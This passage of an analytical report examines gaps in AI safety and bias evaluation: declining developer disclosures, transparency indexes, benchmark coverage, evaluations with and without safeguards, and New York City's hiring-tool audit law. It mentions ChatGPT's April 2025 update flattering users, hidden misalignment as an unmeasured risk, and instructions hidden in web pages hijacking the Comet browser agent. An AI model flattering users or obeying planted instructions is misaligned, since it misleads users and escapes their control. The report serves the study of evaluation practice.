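The sampling and scoring methods exaggerate the gap between developers and outsiders. The researchers found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of these impacts, so a paper on bias was included because it tested for bias. They included developers' reports regardless of content and scored them 0 for every impact left out. A developer that described thorough tests of two impacts and omitted the other five would average 0.86, while an outside paper describing the same two tests, and scored only on those, would get 3.

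The trend over time does not have this problem, because it compares developers' reports with earlier ones. The table gives average scores for models released in selected quarters.

| Quarter | Models | Bias | Environment | All seven impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 4 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| July–September 2023 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| July–September 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
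| April–June 2025 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| July–September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

New companies that report little could account for part of the fall, but reporting also declined within companies. Meta published detailed bias tests with its early Llama models, but only vague mentions with the latest one in the study. Bias reporting then recovered in the last quarter, but environmental reporting did not. Eleven models are too few to show a lasting recovery, since two or three well-documented releases could produce it.

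The researchers also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One interviewee from a company said evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business measures or are required by regulation, and that the company played down bias in the current political climate. Another said companies avoid reporting their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Sensitive content got more attention because offensive output embarrasses the customers who buy the model. Some interviewees gave a more innocent explanation, that good tests for many of these impacts don't exist and take a long time to design.

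These accounts describe both tests that companies did not run and results they did not publish. Neither the ten interviews nor the scores can show which is more common. The scores also measure how fully a developer described a test, so a well-described test with a 5% chance of detecting bias could still score 3. The study left out dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons, which some of the same developers test heavily.

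### Two indexes of transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, from training data to how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Some of that fall came from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the team changed the questions, raised the standard for several of them, and scored four companies for the first time. But some companies also disclosed less. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

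Companies generally published test results, but with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. If a safety test's questions were in a model's training data, the model may pass by repeating memorized answers and still fail when a user words the request differently.

Developers publish even less safety information about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 widely used agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. They asked the companies to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments.

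The index records "none found" where the researchers could find nothing and "none" where they had confirmed that nothing existed. It therefore does not show that 25 developers ran no safety tests. Many of the agents also run on models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has tested, though those tests may miss what happens when an agent can act on a user's accounts. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser that carries out tasks with little supervision, had no published safety tests of its own, and security researchers found in 2025 that instructions hidden in a web page could take control of it.

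### Harms without a test

A survey of available tests gives better evidence that harms go unmeasured, because developers can't run tests that don't exist. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Of these, 170 tested only for known risks, using cases chosen in advance. Another 33 searched for new examples of already understood risks, and only two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen.

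That is partly because a benchmark is a fixed list of questions, which makes it easy to compare models but hard to discover anything new. Red teams and studies of real conversations, which the review does not count, are better suited to discovery. Only about a third of the benchmarks came with an explicit account of their blind spots, which is more worrying because without one a developer can easily mistake a pass for a general finding of safety.

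*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles, from 257 papers published mostly between 2017 and 2023. About 90% concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The remaining 10% covered sustainability, dignity and five other principles.

There were 367 measures for fairness alone, so a shortage of methods is a poor explanation for the fall in reporting on bias. The explanation has some merit, because many of those measures suit a system that makes one kind of decision, such as approving loans, and are hard to apply to a chatbot with thousands of uses. The missing environmental figures are harder to excuse, because developers had published them for earlier models and so knew how to produce them.

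### Do published tests support the conclusions?

Reviews of companies' reasoning come closest to showing how decision-makers treat gaps in the evidence. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examined OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic's reports on their models' dangerous abilities. Its main criticism is that the companies rarely explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe.

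*New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one example. OpenAI judged that its model o3 could not yet help novices create known biological threats but was close to being able to. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the others, and OpenAI did not say what result would have changed its judgment.

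This is a fair criticism, but OpenAI had evidence pointing towards danger and judged it insufficient, which is different from treating a lack of evidence as proof of safety. That judgment may have been right, since the later laboratory trial with novices found that models which did well on written tests gave little measurable help with practical work. Still, OpenAI had not given readers a reason to believe it. The reviews date from 2025 and rest on the critics' own reading of the reports, so they don't show how common the practice is among today's models.

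A company can also test the wrong version of a model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that companies rarely reported tests both with and without safeguards. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80% of a set of dangerous questions but has been trained to refuse 95% of the set. If it refuses at random, it will score 4%. A reader who takes 4% as the model's ability will greatly underestimate what someone could get from it by removing the safeguards. A test without safeguards would show the 80%, but not how well the refusals protect ordinary users.

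Whether a model was tested with or without its safeguards matters most when anyone can download it, because users can retrain it to stop refusing. Meta released Llama 3.1 for download, and its public account of tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks was one sentence, in which Meta said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift". Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether Meta had run those tests with the safeguards or without them. They found better practice at OpenAI, which had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards.

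More complete reports would make such problems easier to spot. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. But *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common way of presenting results, warns that developers may treat a complete report as proof of a good test.

### New York's missing audits

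Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races, but the law does not require any particular result.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The 95% of employers for which they found no audit were not necessarily breaking the law. It covers a tool only if the tool replaces human judgment or weighs heavily in the decision, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. If all 18 audits came from employers using tools that the law covers, 90% complied if there were 20 such employers, and 9% if there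 were 200.

Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, meaning that an outsider can't tell whether the absence of an audit breaks the law. They list seven possible reasons for a missing audit, including that the employer uses no such tool, has never heard of the law, or has posted the audit where nobody can find it. One company told them it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, so it had nothing to audit. But several auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

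Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more than the highest fine, which is $547,500 a year for a violation that continues every day. In the audits that the students found, only nine of 386 comparisons showed a group doing less than 80% as well as the most favoured group, a common warning sign of discrimination. That could mean that the tools were fair or that employers had withheld the worst audits.

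A larger collection of audits suggests that employers do publish some unfavourable results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53% contained at least one comparison below 80%. But 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants, so the groups look equal. If it also rejected 100 applicants of unknown race, and all of them were Black, the true rate for Black applicants would be 25%, half the rate for white applicants. This is an extreme case, and the researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group.

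People have treated AI tools as safe on the basis of audits that could not show it. Some audits used applicant scores that a computer had generated at random, so they could not have found bias in how the tool treats people. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that declared tools to have "passed" when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. One supplier wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of any bias.

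New York City relied on complaints to enforce its AI hiring law, although applicants rarely know whether software has scored them. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", criticised how the city handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

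The city could make a missing audit informative by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a short statement of why it doesn't need one. An employer that filed nothing would then be in breach, and inspectors could check a sample of the statements. Employers that use no such tools would have some paperwork, but much less than an audit requires.

### The cases side by side

The table sorts cases into four situations an outsider may face when no harm has come to light: nobody tested, a weak test found nothing, a strong test found nothing, or a strong test found harm but nobody reported the result or acted on it. Several cases do not fit neatly.

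| Case | Possible harm | Who could have measured it | Situation | Case made for use | What brought the problem to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI prescription renewals in Utah | Unsafe renewals | Doctronic or the state | A weak test found little wrong | Fewer missed doses, with doctors checking | Reviewing doctors queried 9% of renewals |
| Live facial recognition in South Wales | Bias | The police, with volunteers | Nobody ran an adequate test | No sign of bias, and officers check alerts | A lawsuit exposed the lack of a test |
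| UK national face database | Biased false matches | The Home Office | Nobody tested for years, then tests found bias and the public did not hear of it | Useful leads, and officers check matches | A test that the government commissioned |
| Many AI devices cleared by the FDA | Missed diagnoses | Manufacturers | Nobody tested, or the public summary does not say | Resemblance to an earlier device | Recalls and injury reports, which mostly reveal visible faults |
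| Epic's first sepsis model | Missing the cases that doctors miss | Any large hospital, from its own records | A weak test looked good | Epic's accuracy figures | A study by a Michigan team |
| ChatGPT's April 2025 update | Flattery | OpenAI, with saved questions | Nobody measured it, though some testers were uneasy | Users in a trial liked it | Users' complaints |
| Claude Opus 4 | Help with weapons | Anthropic, with much larger trials | Tests left the answer open | Stronger safeguards | No harm shown |
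| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hidden misalignment | Nobody yet, with confidence | Tests of unknown strength found little | Results similar to its predecessor's | No harm shown |
| Waymo on freeways | Driving into construction zones | Waymo, if it had thought of the fault | Probably nobody tested for this fault | Few injuries in earlier driving | Cars entering such zones |
| Hiring tools in New York | Bias | Employers and suppliers | Outsiders usually cannot tell | Many employers said the law did not apply | Researchers found few audits |

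Few of these decisions rested only on a lack of bad news. The South Wales case comes closest, because the lower court noted that it had seen no evidence of bias in software that nobody had properly tested. More often, people relied on a good result about something else. Doctronic had matched doctors in urgent care, ChatGPT's update was popular, and Essex Police borrowed a threshold from a test of another company's product. This error is harder to notice than a missing test, because people can cite a real number.

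Several of the decisions also relied on people to catch the system's mistakes. Utah had doctors review renewals and recorded how often they disagreed with the system, but the police had no count of how many wrong matches their officers caught. The officers' error rate was therefore unmeasured, as the system's was.

The cases differ most in how hard the harm was to measure. Epic's model and ChatGPT's flattery were easy to test, so it is fair to blame the hospitals and OpenAI for not testing them. It would take a very large trial to rule out that a model gives a worrying amount of help with laboratory work, and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule out hidden misalignment. In the last two cases, criticism should focus on the confidence a developer expresses and the precautions it takes.

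Some people also went ahead despite a bad test result, as the police chiefs did with the national database and OpenAI did with GPT-5.1 Instant. They may have accepted too much risk, but that would be a different mistake from clearing a system whose harms have not been measured.

Uncertainty sometimes led to caution, as with the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and Apollo Research's decision not to assess Opus 4.6. Before Anthropic had the results for Opus 4, it had written a rule for what to do if they were unclear. Europe's "no data, no market" rule for chemicals also settles in advance what happens when evidence is lacking. OpenAI had no comparable rule for flattery, so its default was to release the update unless somebody made a strong enough case against it.

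### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Most of these cases became known because a system failed, somebody sued or a researcher suspected a problem. They show that the mistake happens in several fields, but not how often. Suppose organisations clear 1,000 untested systems and 50 of them cause harm, of which journalists report ten. All ten stories will be about an untested system that hurt people, although 95% of the untested systems did no harm. The stories also would not show that testing helps without a count of how often tested systems cause harm.

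The selection can mislead in the other direction too, because harms that are hard to see, such as a device missing slightly too many tumours, are less likely to become cases.

A modest random sample would be a better guide to how common the practice is than many more scandals. British public bodies would be a practical place to start, because many write equality assessments before they use a new system, as Essex Police did. Researchers could draw 100 assessments of AI systems at random and check what each cites as evidence that the system is fair. If the test was missing or inadequate in 30 of them, the true share among all such assessments would probably be between about 22% and 40%.
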